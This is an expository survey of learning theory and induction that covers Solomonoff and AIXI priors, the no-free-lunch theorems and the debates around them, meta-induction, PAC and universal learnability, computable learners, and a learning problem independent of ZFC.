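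An anonymous referee suggested to Neth that someone might adopt the uncomputable prior as their own and use approximations only to calculate its values. Neth grants that this would solve the problem if it were possible, but he doubts that a person or machine whose behaviour depends entirely on computable probabilities could count as having an uncomputable prior. Many uncomputable priors would fit everything that person or machine will ever do, so it is hard to see what would make any one of them theirs.

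### Priors that make AIXI behave badly

Agents have a worse problem than predictors, because the choice of machine can matter forever even if the agent can compute everything. Leike and Hutter showed this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). For almost any computable rule for choosing actions, they construct a universal prior under which AIXI follows the rule as long as it expects the rule to earn more than some small amount of reward. The prior puts most of its weight on environments where any departure from the rule brings zero reward forever.

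For example, suppose the rule is to stay in a room that gives a modest reward at every step, while a better reward lies behind an unlocked door. With such a prior, AIXI expects to lose all future reward if it opens the door. It never opens the door, so it never discovers its mistake. Unlike a predictor, which sees the next symbol whatever it predicted, an agent makes observations that depend on its actions.

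The convergence reply does not help here. Leike and Hutter also showed that AIXI can score close to the minimum on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence if we define AIXI with one universal machine and the measure with another. A bounded agent such as AIXItl can have the same problem, and more computing time would not give it a reason to explore. To avoid the problem these priors cause, we need either a further requirement on the machine or an agent that explores even when it expects to lose reward.

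### The gold-standard defence

Sterkenburg compares the defence of the universal predictor with ideal epistemology, the study of how a reasoner without cognitive limits ought to think. Nobody can make all their beliefs logically consistent, for instance, but consistency is still a reasonable standard. By analogy, the universal predictor could still be the right thing to aim for even though nobody can run it. This answers the simplest objection, that an ideal is worthless if nobody can reach it.

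But someone who removes a contradiction from their beliefs can tell that they have improved, whereas someone who gives an approximation of the universal predictor more computing time cannot tell whether its next prediction will be closer to the ideal's. Any stopping rule that a machine can follow produces an ordinary computable predictor, and Sterkenburg adds that a rule no machine can follow would not make the ideal attainable. This objection defeats the claim that the universal predictor is itself almost usable. It matters less to someone who only wants a good computable predictor and does not expect it to be universal.

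Researchers can still compare two predictors by their log loss on real data, but they don't need Solomonoff's theory to do so.

Sterkenburg also objects that the advice to approximate the universal predictor excludes nothing, because any computable method counts as an approximation under some choice of machine. Laplace's rule, for example, bases its predictions only on how often each symbol has occurred. We can design a machine that generates data according to Laplace's rule if its input begins with a 0, behaves like an ordinary universal machine if the input begins with a thousand 1s, and otherwise prints nothing. This machine is universal, since any program will run on it with a thousand 1s in front. But an approximation limited to programs shorter than a thousand bits will never use anything except Laplace's rule.

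An advocate can fairly call this machine contrived and insist on a simple one, but it is hard to say what makes a machine simple without already having a machine to measure simplicity with. Neth reports that Rathmanner and Hutter considered whether some universal machines are more natural than others but reached no firm conclusion.

Some advocates see the freedom to choose as an advantage. Grau-Moya and colleagues changed the probabilities with which they generated programs, which made interesting programs 137 times more common. They proved that, under mild conditions, such a change yields the universal prior of some other machine, so the ideal version remains universal. They also hope to favour programs relevant to human tasks. Li and Teng's results support this strategy. If a family of sources makes up a share λ of the training data, the average extra error on that family is at most on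 the order of log(1/λ) + η/λ, however rare it was before. But if the training data stay the same and the machine that defines the test sources changes, the bound can become much weaker. If program lengths on the two machines differ by at most 10 bits, the part of the bound that depends on η grows by a factor of 4¹⁰, or about a million.

Deciding which sources deserve a larger share, however, requires knowing or guessing what kinds of problem the learner will face. Sterkenburg concludes that researchers would do better to think about these assumptions, known as inductive biases, than to pursue universality. His objection seems right about what the theory can justify, but the theory can still be a useful source of ideas. For example, *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) describes its neural network as an attempt to approximate the best possible compression method, and names the prize Hutter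 founded for compressing Wikipedia as its original inspiration. But the convergence theorem for the universal predictor does not apply to such a system, and its success depends on how well its own biases suit the problems it meets.

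## Can a learner do without assumptions?

Many researchers in machine learning hold that every learner must have inductive biases, and that this alone rules out a universal learner. They usually cite two results known as the no-free-lunch theorems. David Wolpert published the first in 1996. It covers supervised learning, in which a learner studies labelled examples and then labels new inputs. He and William Macready published the second, on optimisation, in 1997.

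### Eight kinds of oatmeal

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the first theorem with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. A target function assigns "tasty" or "not tasty" to each kind, so there are 2⁸ = 256 such functions.

Suppose a learner has tried five kinds, found none of them tasty, and must predict the other three. (The original example leaves two kinds untried.) Eight target functions agree with the results so far, one for each way of labelling the remaining kinds. The table shows how many errors three learners make. In the labels, 1 means tasty and 0 means not tasty.

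| True labels | Learner predicting 000 | Learner predicting 111 | Learner predicting 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 001 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 010 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 100 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 011 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 101 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 110 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 111 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Averaged over the eight rows, a learner that expects more of the same gets half its predictions wrong, and so does a learner that expects the opposite. Any three predictions match one row completely, differ from three rows in one place, from three rows in two places, and from one row in all three. This count is the same whatever the five known labels are.

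Wolpert proved that all learning algorithms have the same average error on inputs outside the training examples, if the set of inputs is finite and every target function is given equal weight. With two possible labels, that error is one half.

The theorem applies when each prediction is scored as right or wrong, but it can fail for other ways of scoring. Suppose the penalty is the square of the difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Someone who always gives a probability of 1/2 has a penalty of 1/4 each time, while someone who always gives a probability of 0 or 1 has an average penalty of 1/2.

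The 1997 theorem is about searching for an input that gives a function a high or low value, such as the shortest route through a list of cities. The algorithm tries an input, sees its value, and then chooses another. It never has to predict a value it has not seen, and we score it only on the values it finds.

For example, suppose each of three boxes may or may not contain a coin, which gives eight possible arrangements. In four of them, a search finds its first coin in the first box it opens. In two it finds it in the second box, in one in the third, and in one there is no coin to find. These counts are the same whatever order the search opens the boxes in, even if it chooses the next box based on what was in the last. Wolpert and Macready proved that all search algorithms perform equally well on average if we weight all functions equally and never count the same input twice. A method that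 always moves towards lower values then finds low values no more often, on average, than one that moves towards higher values.

### What the average assumes

Both theorems depend on giving all functions equal weight. Each of the 256 target functions has a weight of 1/256, which is also the probability that eight tosses of a fair coin give any particular series of labels. Weighting the functions equally is therefore the same as assuming that the labels are set by fair coin tosses, and past tosses don't help predict future ones. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) point out in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* that someone who had seen a million 1s in a row would still have to consider 0 and 1 equally likely to come next.

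Carnap had considered this weighting in 1950 and rejected it, because anyone who adopted it would never learn from experience. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz describes Wolpert's theorem as a generalisation of Carnap's result in his lecture slides *Meta-Induction* (2020). He has also pointed out that, for infinite sequences, equal weighting gives the computable ones a total probability of zero. This is why Wolpert's theorem does not contradict Solomonoff's, which is only about computable sources.

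Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, replies that he uses equal weighting as a mathematical tool and does not claim that it describes the world. An algorithm does well if it suits the distribution of problems it meets, and knowing only that this distribution is uneven does not tell us which algorithm suits it. He adds a theorem that averages over all possible weightings of the functions, and under this average too, all algorithms perform equally well.

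However, averaging over all weightings equally gives every function the same weight, which is the equal weighting we started with. Schurz (2023) makes this objection in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*. Sterkenburg and Grünwald likewise argue that Wolpert must justify equal weighting and that his critics need not justify an alternative.

Wolpert's best example is two scientists with the same set of learning algorithms. One holds back some of the data and chooses the algorithm that best predicts the held-back data, a standard method called cross-validation. The other chooses the algorithm that predicts it worst. By the theorem, the second scientist wins as often as the first, if we weight each win by its size. Wolpert admits that it is hard to construct a case where the second scientist wins, and that no real scientist would work like the second. He infers that scientists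 rely on some assumption about the world, which nobody has yet stated formally.

### A version without the average

A weaker theorem holds without any weighting. For every learner, there is a target function on which it does badly and some other learner does well. In the oatmeal example, one target function makes all three of a learner's predictions wrong, but a learner that assumed that function from the start would get all three right. Putnam's adversary gives the same kind of result for computable predictors.

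This supports the common view that every learner rests on restrictive assumptions. But whether the weaker theorem holds depends on which learners and targets we allow. If every source is computable but the learner need not be, the universal predictor succeeds on every source, so no other learner can succeed where it fails. Sterkenburg replies that restricting sources to computable ones is itself an inductive assumption. The remaining disagreement is about how much such an assumption excludes.

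### Preferring short descriptions

Rathmanner and Hutter argue that the universal predictor assumes only that the environment has some structure, without specifying what kind. Wolpert does not think this undermines his theorems, because weighting hypotheses by the length of their programs "simply makes an assumption for a particular prior". It is an assumption, as he says, but a much weaker one than assuming that the data come from coin tosses.

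The two assumptions lead to different losses when they are wrong. If the data are coin tosses, the universal predictor's total log loss exceeds the best possible by only a fixed number of bits, because a very short program describes a fair coin. Someone who assumes coin tosses when the data follow a computable pattern loses one bit per symbol forever, while the universal predictor's total loss on the same data stays finite.

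Goldblum and colleagues argue that real data have short descriptions and that neural networks are biased toward them. Using an ordinary compression program, they reduced a large collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes, including the program needed to unpack it. After they shuffled the data, the same method reduced it only to 837 megabytes, so much of the saving came from the order of the text. They calculated that the chance of random data compressing as well as the reviews did is less than one in 10 to the power of a billion.

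They also proved their own no-free-lunch theorem, which shows why random labels are impossible to learn. A classifier can save bits on random labels only by storing information about them in its own description. For example, a classifier with a 10,000-bit description can save only about 10,000 bits, or 1%, on a million random yes-or-no labels. This limit doesn't apply to labels that follow a short rule.

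To test whether a network's biases restrict it to one subject, Goldblum and colleagues turned each row of tables on subjects such as airline delays and advertising clicks into an image, with one pixel per feature. They trained a network designed for photographs on these images. The design of such networks assumes that neighbouring pixels are related, which was not true here, but the network still predicted the labels well. A mathematical guarantee based only on how far the trained network could be compressed accounted for most of its accuracy.

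Another experiment used number sequences generated by short formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The language model GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probabilities to sequences that needed longer formulas, and the effect was stronger in larger versions of the model. Even untrained GPT-2 networks with random weights produced simple sequences more often. When they generated a million strings of ten bits, repetitive strings such as 0000000000 and 0101010101 came up far more often than irregular ones.

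These experiments suggest that equal weighting poorly describes the problems researchers work on. But researchers collect datasets they expect to be learnable, so the datasets are not a fair sample of everything in the world. Data can also have a short description and still be unlearnable in practice, as secure ciphers show. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that Transformers do a limited amount of computation on each input and so cannot carry out many simple algorithms. The networks are therefore biased toward a narrower kind of simplicity than low Kolmogorov complexity.

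Some practitioners take the no-free-lunch theorems to mean that a person must choose the right method for each problem. Goldblum and colleagues reply that a program can make this choice. If it picks from 100 million models by testing them on 20,000 held-back examples, there is a 99% probability that the chosen model's error on new data will be less than 3.4 percentage points above its test error. This guarantee assumes that the new data come from the same source as the test examples, and it is useful only if at least one of the models is good.

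### Justification relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald take a position between these two. They point out that the no-free-lunch theorems treat a learning algorithm as a fixed rule that turns data into conclusions, but many standard algorithms also need the user to supply a model, which is a set of candidate rules or a prior. The model contains the inductive bias, and the same algorithm can work with many models.

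One such algorithm, empirical risk minimisation, picks the rule in the model that makes the fewest errors on the examples. If the model has N rules and the n examples are drawn independently from one source, the algorithm's expected error exceeds that of the best rule in the model by at most √(ln N / 2n). With a million rules and 10,000 examples, this is about 2.6 percentage points. An algorithm that picked the rule with the most errors would instead do about as badly as the worst rule in the model. This is a good reason to use empirical risk minimisation, whichever model we choose.

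The guarantee is consistent with Wolpert's theorem because it compares the algorithm only with the rules in the model. When possible inputs far outnumber examples, all million rules are wrong about half the time on most target functions. The best rule is then hardly better than the worst, so the choice between the two algorithms makes almost no difference.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald connect this with the philosopher Elliott Sober's criticism of Hume. Hume thought all induction relied on the principle that nature is uniform. Sober replied that every inductive inference needs some assumption, but that this doesn't mean they all need the same one. Someone predicting tides and someone predicting elections can each defend a specific assumption without defending a general claim about nature.

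This does not justify any model unconditionally, as *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) also emphasises. The reasons for considering a model suitable will usually rely on earlier evidence and further assumptions. This also does not produce a universal learner, because empirical risk minimisation needs a model to make predictions, and the model gives it a bias like any other learner's. The procedure is general in the same way as the hypothetico-deductive method, regarded as a plan for building learners.

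### Schurz's meta-induction

Schurz tries to justify induction without assuming anything about the world. Because no method can succeed in a world without patterns, he aims for optimality rather than reliability. Reichenbach's defence of induction had the same aim, but a clairvoyant might succeed where induction failed. *In Search for Optimal Methods* (Schurz, 2023) explains how to avoid this problem by applying induction to methods instead of events. If the clairvoyant has the best record, the meta-inductivist follows the clairvoyant.

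Simply copying whichever method has done best so far is not safe, because a rival could predict well until someone copied it and then start making mistakes. Schurz's preferred version takes a weighted average of all the predictions, with weights that grow exponentially with each method's past success. It can use any method whose predictions and track record are available. With m methods and n predictions, its average score falls short of the best method's by at most

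1.77 × √(ln m / n),

where scores run from 0 to 1. For ten methods, this is about 0.085 after 1,000 predictions and 0.0085 after 100,000. The bound holds for every sequence of events, even if some of the methods are trying to deceive the meta-inductivist. It requires that a prediction can be any number between 0 and 1, and that averaging two predictions never gives a worse penalty than the average of their penalties.

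The bound does not conflict with Putnam's argument, because it compares meta-induction only with the available methods. An adversary can still make all the meta-inductivist's predictions bad, but this would violate the bound only if some available method did much better. Because of this restriction, meta-induction is not a universal learner. If all the available methods predict poorly, it will too, as Schurz accepts.

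Schurz then uses this result to defend ordinary induction. Scientific methods have so far predicted better than their non-inductive rivals, so a meta-inductivist has reason to keep favouring them. He argues that this defence is not circular, because the case for meta-induction is purely mathematical.

In *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, Wolpert (2021) accepts the bound but denies that it solves Hume's problem. Averaged over all target functions, meta-induction is still wrong half the time, like every other method. Its advantage appears only when we compare methods on one function at a time. Suppose method A makes 100 fewer errors than method B on one function, but one more error on each of 100 others. Their averages are equal, yet A never does much worse than B, while B sometimes does much worse than A. Wolpert calls this a "head-to-head" distinction and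 argues that it gives no reason to prefer A under the usual versions of Bayesian decision theory.

Schurz answers that Wolpert's equal weighting gives zero probability to all the infinite sequences on which meta-induction does better than inferior methods in the long run. There are uncountably many such sequences, and they are the only ones on which an intelligent method has any chance of success. In the short run, he argues, a small regret is worth accepting for a method that does well when there are patterns and avoids large losses when there are none.

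Wolpert also points out that statistical physics successfully treats all microscopic arrangements of a system as equally probable. Schurz replies that these are probabilities in nature, whereas a prior is a degree of belief before any evidence. Physicists also know from experiments that equal weighting works for such systems, so its success there cannot justify using it before we have any evidence.

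Schurz has the stronger argument about averages, because his bound holds for each sequence and so does not depend on how the sequences are weighted. But Wolpert is right that Hume's problem remains. Hume asked what reason we have to expect the next prediction to be correct, and the bound does not provide one. It guarantees only that, over many predictions, we will do nearly as well as the best method we had.

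### Hume's problem and human learners

Hume argued that logic cannot prove induction will work, because supposing that it will fail involves no contradiction, and that experience cannot show it without assuming that past experience is a guide to the future. The no-free-lunch theorems concern only the first claim. They make it more precise by covering every learning algorithm, including ones nobody would call inductive, and by counting the cases where each one fails. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that the theorems do not deepen Hume's scepticism, and that justifying a learner's conclusions leads back to his original problem.

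Lauc (2018) argues in *How Gruesome are the No-free-lunch Theorems for Machine Learning?* that the theorems correspond to a different puzzle, Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction". Goodman called a thing "grue" if it is examined before a certain future date and is green, or is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two descriptions lead to different predictions for emeralds first examined after that date. The oatmeal example has the same structure, because the five known labels fit eight continuations. Someone certain that the past is a guide to the future would still need to know which continuation to choose.

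The theorems have little bearing on whether humans are general learners. Hassabis mentioned the no-free-lunch theorem when he conceded that every finite system must specialise to some degree. But a person, a chess program and a tossed coin all score the same on Wolpert's average, so it cannot show that people are more specialised than other learners. When there are many inputs, nearly all the functions in that average are patternless, like those in LeCun's count.

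The weaker theorem does apply to people if their brains are machines, since a brain's starting state and its experience would then determine its conclusions. It implies that each person would fail at some possible task at which another learner would succeed. That rules out a universal human learner, but it does not establish that anyone will ever meet such a task.

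## Statistical learners that succeed whenever success is possible

The no-free-lunch theorems apply to a fixed amount of data. If a learner can keep collecting examples, a single method can eventually succeed on a very wide range of problems. Statisticians have known of such methods since the 1970s.

In the standard setting, an unknown probability distribution generates independent pairs, each consisting of an input and a yes-or-no label. The learner sees n pairs and chooses a rule for labelling inputs. Its error is the probability that this rule mislabels the next input. A method is universally consistent if, for every distribution, its expected error approaches the lowest possible error as n grows. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) credits the statistician Charles Stone with the first proof, in 1977, that such methods exist.

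The nearest-neighbour method is one such learner. To label a new input, it finds the k most similar examples and takes a majority vote. If k grows with the number of examples, n, but more slowly, the neighbours get ever closer to the new input. Their labels then have nearly the same probabilities as its own, and a vote among many of them shows which label is more likely. The true rule doesn't have to be simple or even computable.

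However, nobody can say how long this will take. For any learner and any error bound that shrinks to zero, however slowly, there is a distribution on which the learner's error is at least as large as the bound for infinitely many sample sizes. For example, suppose the inputs come from an endless list of unrelated names, and somebody has labelled each name by tossing a coin. The learner can only memorise the labels. Suppose also that the chance of the next name lying beyond the kth on the list is 1/log₂(k + 2). After n examples the learner has seen at most n names, so the next one is new with a probability of at least 1/log₂(n + 2), and a guess about a new name is wrong half the time. After a million examples, the expected error is still at least 2.5%. Reducing it to 1% takes at least 10¹⁵ examples, and 0.5% takes at least 10³⁰.

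### A sample size fixed in advance

PAC learning also requires that, for any permitted error ε and chance of failure δ, some fixed number of examples be enough for every distribution. No learner can meet this requirement for all rules. For any sample size n, we can take 2n equally likely inputs and label each by a fair coin toss. The sample covers at most half of the inputs, and the learner mislabels half of the rest on average, so its expected error is at least 25%.

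PAC learning is therefore always relative to a class of rules. In the simplest version, some rule in the class fits the source perfectly. Take the rules that label every number between two limits a and b positive and all others negative. A learner can return the shortest interval that contains all the positive examples. This interval lies inside the true one, so the learner errs only in the two strips at the ends. For the error to exceed ε, one of the strips must have a probability of more than ε/2 and contain none of the n examples. The chance of that is at most 2(1 − ε/2)ⁿ. With 1,000 examples, the chance of an error above 1% is at most about 1.3%. With 2,000, it is less than one in 10,000. These figures hold for every distribution and every pair of limits.

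The VC dimension of this class is 2, because intervals can label any two numbers in all four ways, but no interval contains the smallest and largest of three numbers without the middle one. A class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, a result textbooks call the fundamental theorem of statistical learning. If the dimension is infinite, then for every n the class can label some 2n inputs in every possible way, and the coin-toss argument applies. If the dimension is a finite number d, the best guaranteed error shrinks in proportion to d/n.

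### Three possible speeds

A PAC guarantee covers the worst distribution for each sample size n, and that distribution may change as n grows. In practice, the distribution usually stays the same while the learner collects more data. Bousquet and colleagues therefore asked how quickly the error can fall on each fixed distribution if the constants in the rate may depend on the distribution. They assumed that rules in the class can fit the distribution with error as close to zero as we like. Apart from trivial classes of one or two rules, they found only three possibilities: the error can fall exponentially, it can fall in proportion to 1/n but no faster, or no rate holds for all distributions.

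| Class of rules | VC dimension | Best rate on every source |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes from t upwards", for whole numbers | 1 | Exponential |
| "Yes from t upwards", for real numbers | 1 | 1/n |
| Any subset of a single block, where the blocks contain 1, 2, 3, ... items | Infinite | Exponential |
| All rules | Infinite | Arbitrarily slow |

With whole numbers, the learner makes no more mistakes once it has seen the largest input below t that ever occurs and the smallest one at or above t. The chance that it has missed either falls exponentially with the number of examples. Real numbers can lie arbitrarily close to t on both sides, so there is always a gap between the nearest examples, which typically shrinks like 1/n after n examples. The class of blocks isn't PAC learnable, because blocks can be arbitrarily large. But one example labelled yes is enough to identify the rule's block, which leaves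 only finitely many possible rules.

Which rate applies depends on a game between an adversary and the learner. The adversary names inputs one at a time, and the learner labels each one, trying to reach a combination of labels that no rule in the class fits. With real thresholds, the adversary can keep the game going forever by always naming the midpoint of the interval where t may still lie. With whole-number thresholds, the learner can answer yes to the first input, which leaves finitely many thresholds, and then rule those out. Exponential rates are possible exactly when the adversary has no strategy for keeping the game going forever. Such a strategy would be an infinite Littlestone tree. A second version of the game is harder for the adversary, which must name one input in the first round, two in the second, three in the third, and so on. If the adversary can also keep this version going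 forever, learning can be arbitrarily slow.

The choice of method matters more here than in PAC learning, where any procedure that returns a rule fitting the data works. Bousquet and colleagues give examples of classes that can be learned at an exponential rate, but on which some such procedures learn arbitrarily slowly. *Multiclass Learnability Beyond the PAC Framework* extends the classification into three rates to problems with any fixed number of labels.

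### Assuming only that learning is possible

All these results require independent examples from one source. In *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible*, Hanneke (2017) dropped that requirement. The inputs can come from any random process and depend on one another in any way, while a fixed, unknown function labels each one. He reasoned that anyone who sets out to learn has already assumed that learning is possible, and asked whether a learner could rely on that assumption alone.

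Hanneke calls a learner universally consistent under a process if its average loss tends to zero, with probability 1, for every measurable labelling function. (Measurability ensures that the probabilities are well defined.) A learner is optimistically universal if it is universally consistent under every process where some learner is. If such a learner fails on some function under a process, no learner can succeed on every function under that process, though another might succeed on that particular function.

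Whether such a learner exists depends on what it sees after its first n labelled examples.

| What the learner sees later | Optimistically universal learner |
|---|---|
| Nothing that it can learn from | None, for inputs such as real numbers |
| New inputs without their labels | Exists |
| New inputs, and each correct label after its prediction | Exists |

Hanneke proved the first two results. The same processes allow learning in both cases. Seeing unlabelled inputs therefore does not make more processes learnable, but it lets one learner handle them all. He left the last case open and offered $5,000 for a solution when the inputs are points in ordinary space.

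Blanchard (2022) solved it in *Universal Online Learning* with a small change to the nearest-neighbour method. The ordinary method copies the label of the most similar past example. It is not optimistically universal, because under some processes a few examples are repeatedly the closest match for new inputs and cause a mistake each time. Blanchard's learner predicts in the same way but deletes each example after using it twice, so no example can cause more than two mistakes.

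This is the closest theorem to the idea of a system that learns whatever can be learned. It applies if the following conditions hold:

- The inputs have a measure of distance, and some countable set of reference points comes arbitrarily close to every input.
- The label is a fixed function of the input, with no noise.
- The loss from a single prediction cannot exceed some limit.
- Success means that the average loss tends to zero.

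Blanchard also proved that a process allows this kind of learning exactly when, for every division of the possible inputs into countably many regions, the number of regions visited in the first T steps becomes a negligible share of T as T grows. Independent draws from the same distribution always meet this condition, even if no input ever occurs twice.

The process 1, 2, 3, ... does not meet this condition, because if each number is its own region, T steps visit T regions. An adversary can then use Putnam's construction to give each number the opposite of the label the learner predicts. Predicting a sequence of 0s and 1s from the position of the next symbol is a problem of this kind, so the theorem gives no guarantee even for 010101.... Blanchard's learner gets every symbol after the first wrong, because the closest past position is always the one just before. If we gave it the previous symbol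 as input, it would soon stop making mistakes, but we would have to know that the previous symbol was relevant.

The theorem also gives no rate of convergence, and an average loss that tends to zero still allows infinitely many mistakes. Hanneke proved that no statistical test can reliably determine, even in the long run, whether a process allows universal learning, so anyone applying the theorem has to assume that their process does.

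The limit on losses is also essential. Blanchard, Cosson and Hanneke (2022) showed in *Universal Online Learning with Unbounded Losses* that without it, universal learning is possible only when the input process produces finitely many different inputs, in which case memorisation is enough.

We can instead make assumptions about the labels. If the labelling function belongs to a known class with no infinite Littlestone tree, a single learner makes only finitely many mistakes under every process. For classes with such a tree, *A Theory of Optimistically Universal Online Learnability for General Concept Classes* proves that every learner has some process on which its average error rate exceeds one half with positive probability.

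### Learners that a machine can run

Blanchard's method is easy to program, but a class counts as PAC learnable if a suitable learner exists as a mathematical function, even if no machine can compute it. In 2020 Agarwal and colleagues introduced computable PAC learning, in which the learner must be a program that takes examples and returns a program for labelling inputs.

*On characterizations of learnability with computable learners* (Sterkenburg, 2022) describes one of their examples. Rule i labels the number 2i yes, and also labels 2i + 1 yes if the ith program halts when given its own number. Suppose the learner must return a rule from the class. If all its examples are the number 2i with the label yes, it has to return rule i, and we can then find out whether program i halts by applying that rule to 2i + 1. No computable learner can return the right rule for every i. But a computable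 learner can succeed if it may return rules outside the class. It can label yes only the numbers that were labelled yes in its examples, since no rule in the class labels more than two numbers yes.

Sterkenburg proved that no computable learner can learn another class, even if it may return rules outside the class. In this class, rule s accepts program x if x halts on its own number within s steps. A machine can apply any of these rules. The VC dimension is only 1, because no rule accepts only the slower of two programs to halt.

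Suppose a computable learner needed only m examples to reach a low error on this class. Given any 2m programs, we could test the learner on every possible labelling of them. The learner receives at most half of the labels, so its error must be high on some labelling, and no rule in the class can produce that labelling. We could therefore calculate, for any 2m programs, a pattern of halting that never occurs. But we could then write 2m programs that contain one another's numbers, calculate this pattern, and halt or run forever as needed to produce it. After enough steps, some rule in the class would match the pattern, which is a contradiction.

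*Find a witness or shatter* (Delle Rose, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2023) turned this argument into an exact criterion. A class has a VC dimension of at most k if every set of k + 1 inputs has a pattern of labels that no rule in the class produces. Its effective VC dimension is at most k if a machine can also find such a pattern for every set. A class has a computable learner exactly when its effective VC dimension is finite. Sterkenburg's class has an ordinary VC dimension of 1 but an infinite effective one.

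Sterkenburg's criterion applies when the learner must return a rule from the class and a machine must be able to calculate how many examples are enough. It requires that the class have finite VC dimension and that a machine be able to find a rule in the class with the fewest errors on any set of examples. The criterion changes if a machine need not be able to calculate the number of examples. Delle Rose and colleagues constructed a class that a machine can learn using rules from the class, but no computable function can bound the sample size required, so users would have no general way to calculate when to stop collecting data. Ackerman, Asilis and colleagues found a similar gap for inputs that vary continuously in *On computable learning of continuous features* (2021).

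Most of these classes have the halting problem built into them. For intervals, a simple program finds the rule with the fewest errors, and the same is true of many commonly used classes. The results show that statistical learnability does not guarantee a computable learner, but they give little reason to expect that an ordinary class lacks one.

### A problem that the axioms leave open

The usual axioms of mathematics, called ZFC, cannot settle whether a learner exists for one particular problem. Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues described the problem in *A learning problem that is independent of the set theory ZFC axioms* (2017) and published a version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019. The learner sees points between 0 and 1 drawn from an unknown distribution that is concentrated on a countable set. It must name a finite set of points that contains nearly all the probability, and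 the same number of examples must be enough for every such distribution.

They translated this into a game. Alice receives a finite set of points and sends a few of them to Bob, who must name a finite set that contains everything Alice received. If the points are whole numbers, she needs to send only the largest, say 83, and Bob names all the whole numbers from 0 to 83. This does not work for real numbers, because infinitely many of them lie below any point in the interval except 0. The learning problem has a solution exactly when some fixed number of points is always enough for Alice to send.

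Whether there is depends on how many real numbers exist. The infinite sizes begin with ℵ₀, the number of whole numbers, followed by ℵ₁, ℵ₂ and so on. Alice needs no more than k points exactly when the size of the whole set is below ℵₖ. If there are ℵ₁ real numbers, as the continuum hypothesis states, two points are therefore enough. The real numbers can then be arranged in an order, different from the usual one, in which each has only countably many predecessors, and each one's predecessors can be numbered 1, 2, 3, .... Alice sends the point that comes last in this order, along with the one of her other points that has the highest number among its predecessors. Bob names the last point and all its predecessors up to that number.

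If the number of reals is ℵ₂, Alice needs three points. If it is larger than every ℵₖ with k finite, no fixed number is enough. If the ZFC axioms are consistent, they are consistent with each of these possibilities, so they neither prove nor refute that the learning problem has a solution.

Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that this case "may not arise in practical ML applications". Alice and Bob's ordering of the reals comes from the axiom of choice, which guarantees that an ordering exists without showing how to construct it. In *Machine learning and the Continuum Hypothesis* (2019), the mathematician K. P. Hart considered only learners that are Borel measurable, as explicitly defined functions normally are. He proved that no such learner solves the problem, however many reals there are, and concluded that the learning is impossible. He also pointed out that the original motivation,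 choosing the best advertisement to show to a website's visitors, does not require real numbers. If fractions are used instead, Alice again needs to send only one point. A digital computer can represent only countably many inputs, so the size of the continuum makes no difference to any learner that runs on one.

A newer example shows that the problem also arises outside this unusual task. In *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC*, Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra (2026) studied learners that see only yes examples and must return a rule from the class. Each rule in their class says yes either to a single item or to every member of a huge set A plus one marker from a series. A learner that has seen many members of A must pick a marker, which may be wrong. Picking it at random makes any particular mistake unlikely, and a learner that does so provably succeeds. Without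 random numbers, the choice can depend only on the examples. If A is large enough, the learner must then make the same choice for all samples of a given size from some infinite part of A, and an adversary can exploit this. For a suitable A, the ZFC axioms do not settle whether a learner without random numbers exists. As with the earlier problem, this cannot happen if there are only countably many inputs.

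### Deciding whether a class is learnable

Taylor (2019), in *Learnability Can Be Independent of ZFC Axioms*, distinguishes a statement that the axioms can neither prove nor disprove from an undecidable question, which no machine can answer for every case. Learnability is also undecidable, and the proof of this needs only whole numbers and computable rules.

Caro (2021) showed in *Undecidability of Learnability* how to turn any program into a class that is PAC learnable exactly when the program halts. In one such class, each rule labels finitely many numbers positive, and the program must still be running after each of those numbers of steps. If the program halts after 500 steps, no rule labels 500 or any larger number positive, so the class is finite and learnable. If the program never halts, the rules can label any finite set of numbers in every possible way, so the VC dimension is infinite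 and the class is not learnable. An algorithm that decided learnability would therefore solve the halting problem. Earlier work that Caro cites implies that no machine can even make successive guesses about learnability that always settle on the right answer.

Sterkenburg gave a more general argument that covers any definition of learnability and any family of classes built from a full list of programs. No algorithm can tell which classes in such a family are learnable, unless all of them are or none are.

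Caro also constructed a class that is learnable exactly when a given set of axioms is consistent. If the axioms are consistent, the class contains only the rule that always outputs "no", so a learner that always outputs "no" makes no mistakes. If they are also strong enough for arithmetic, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that they cannot prove the class is learnable.

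## Are the world's learning problems the hard ones?

A theorem that no fast learner can handle every fast source does not settle whether the sources that defeat a given learner occur in practice. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue that building a machine that behaves like a person by training it on human behaviour, which many engineers want to do, is one of the hard problems. Hassabis has conjectured almost the opposite, that learning algorithms can efficiently model any pattern in nature.

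### Dr. Ingenia's task

Van Rooij and colleagues accept that human cognition is a form of computation, so they agree that some program could in principle behave like a person. But they deny that this makes it feasible to find one.

"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" describes an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Her data are pairs, each consisting of a situation and something a human did in it, with no errors or sampling bias. She may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. The standard for success is also very low. Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours, and a human might display any of ten of them in a given situation. Picking at random would produce a human behaviour 1% of the time, and Dr. Ingenia's program only has to do slightly better.

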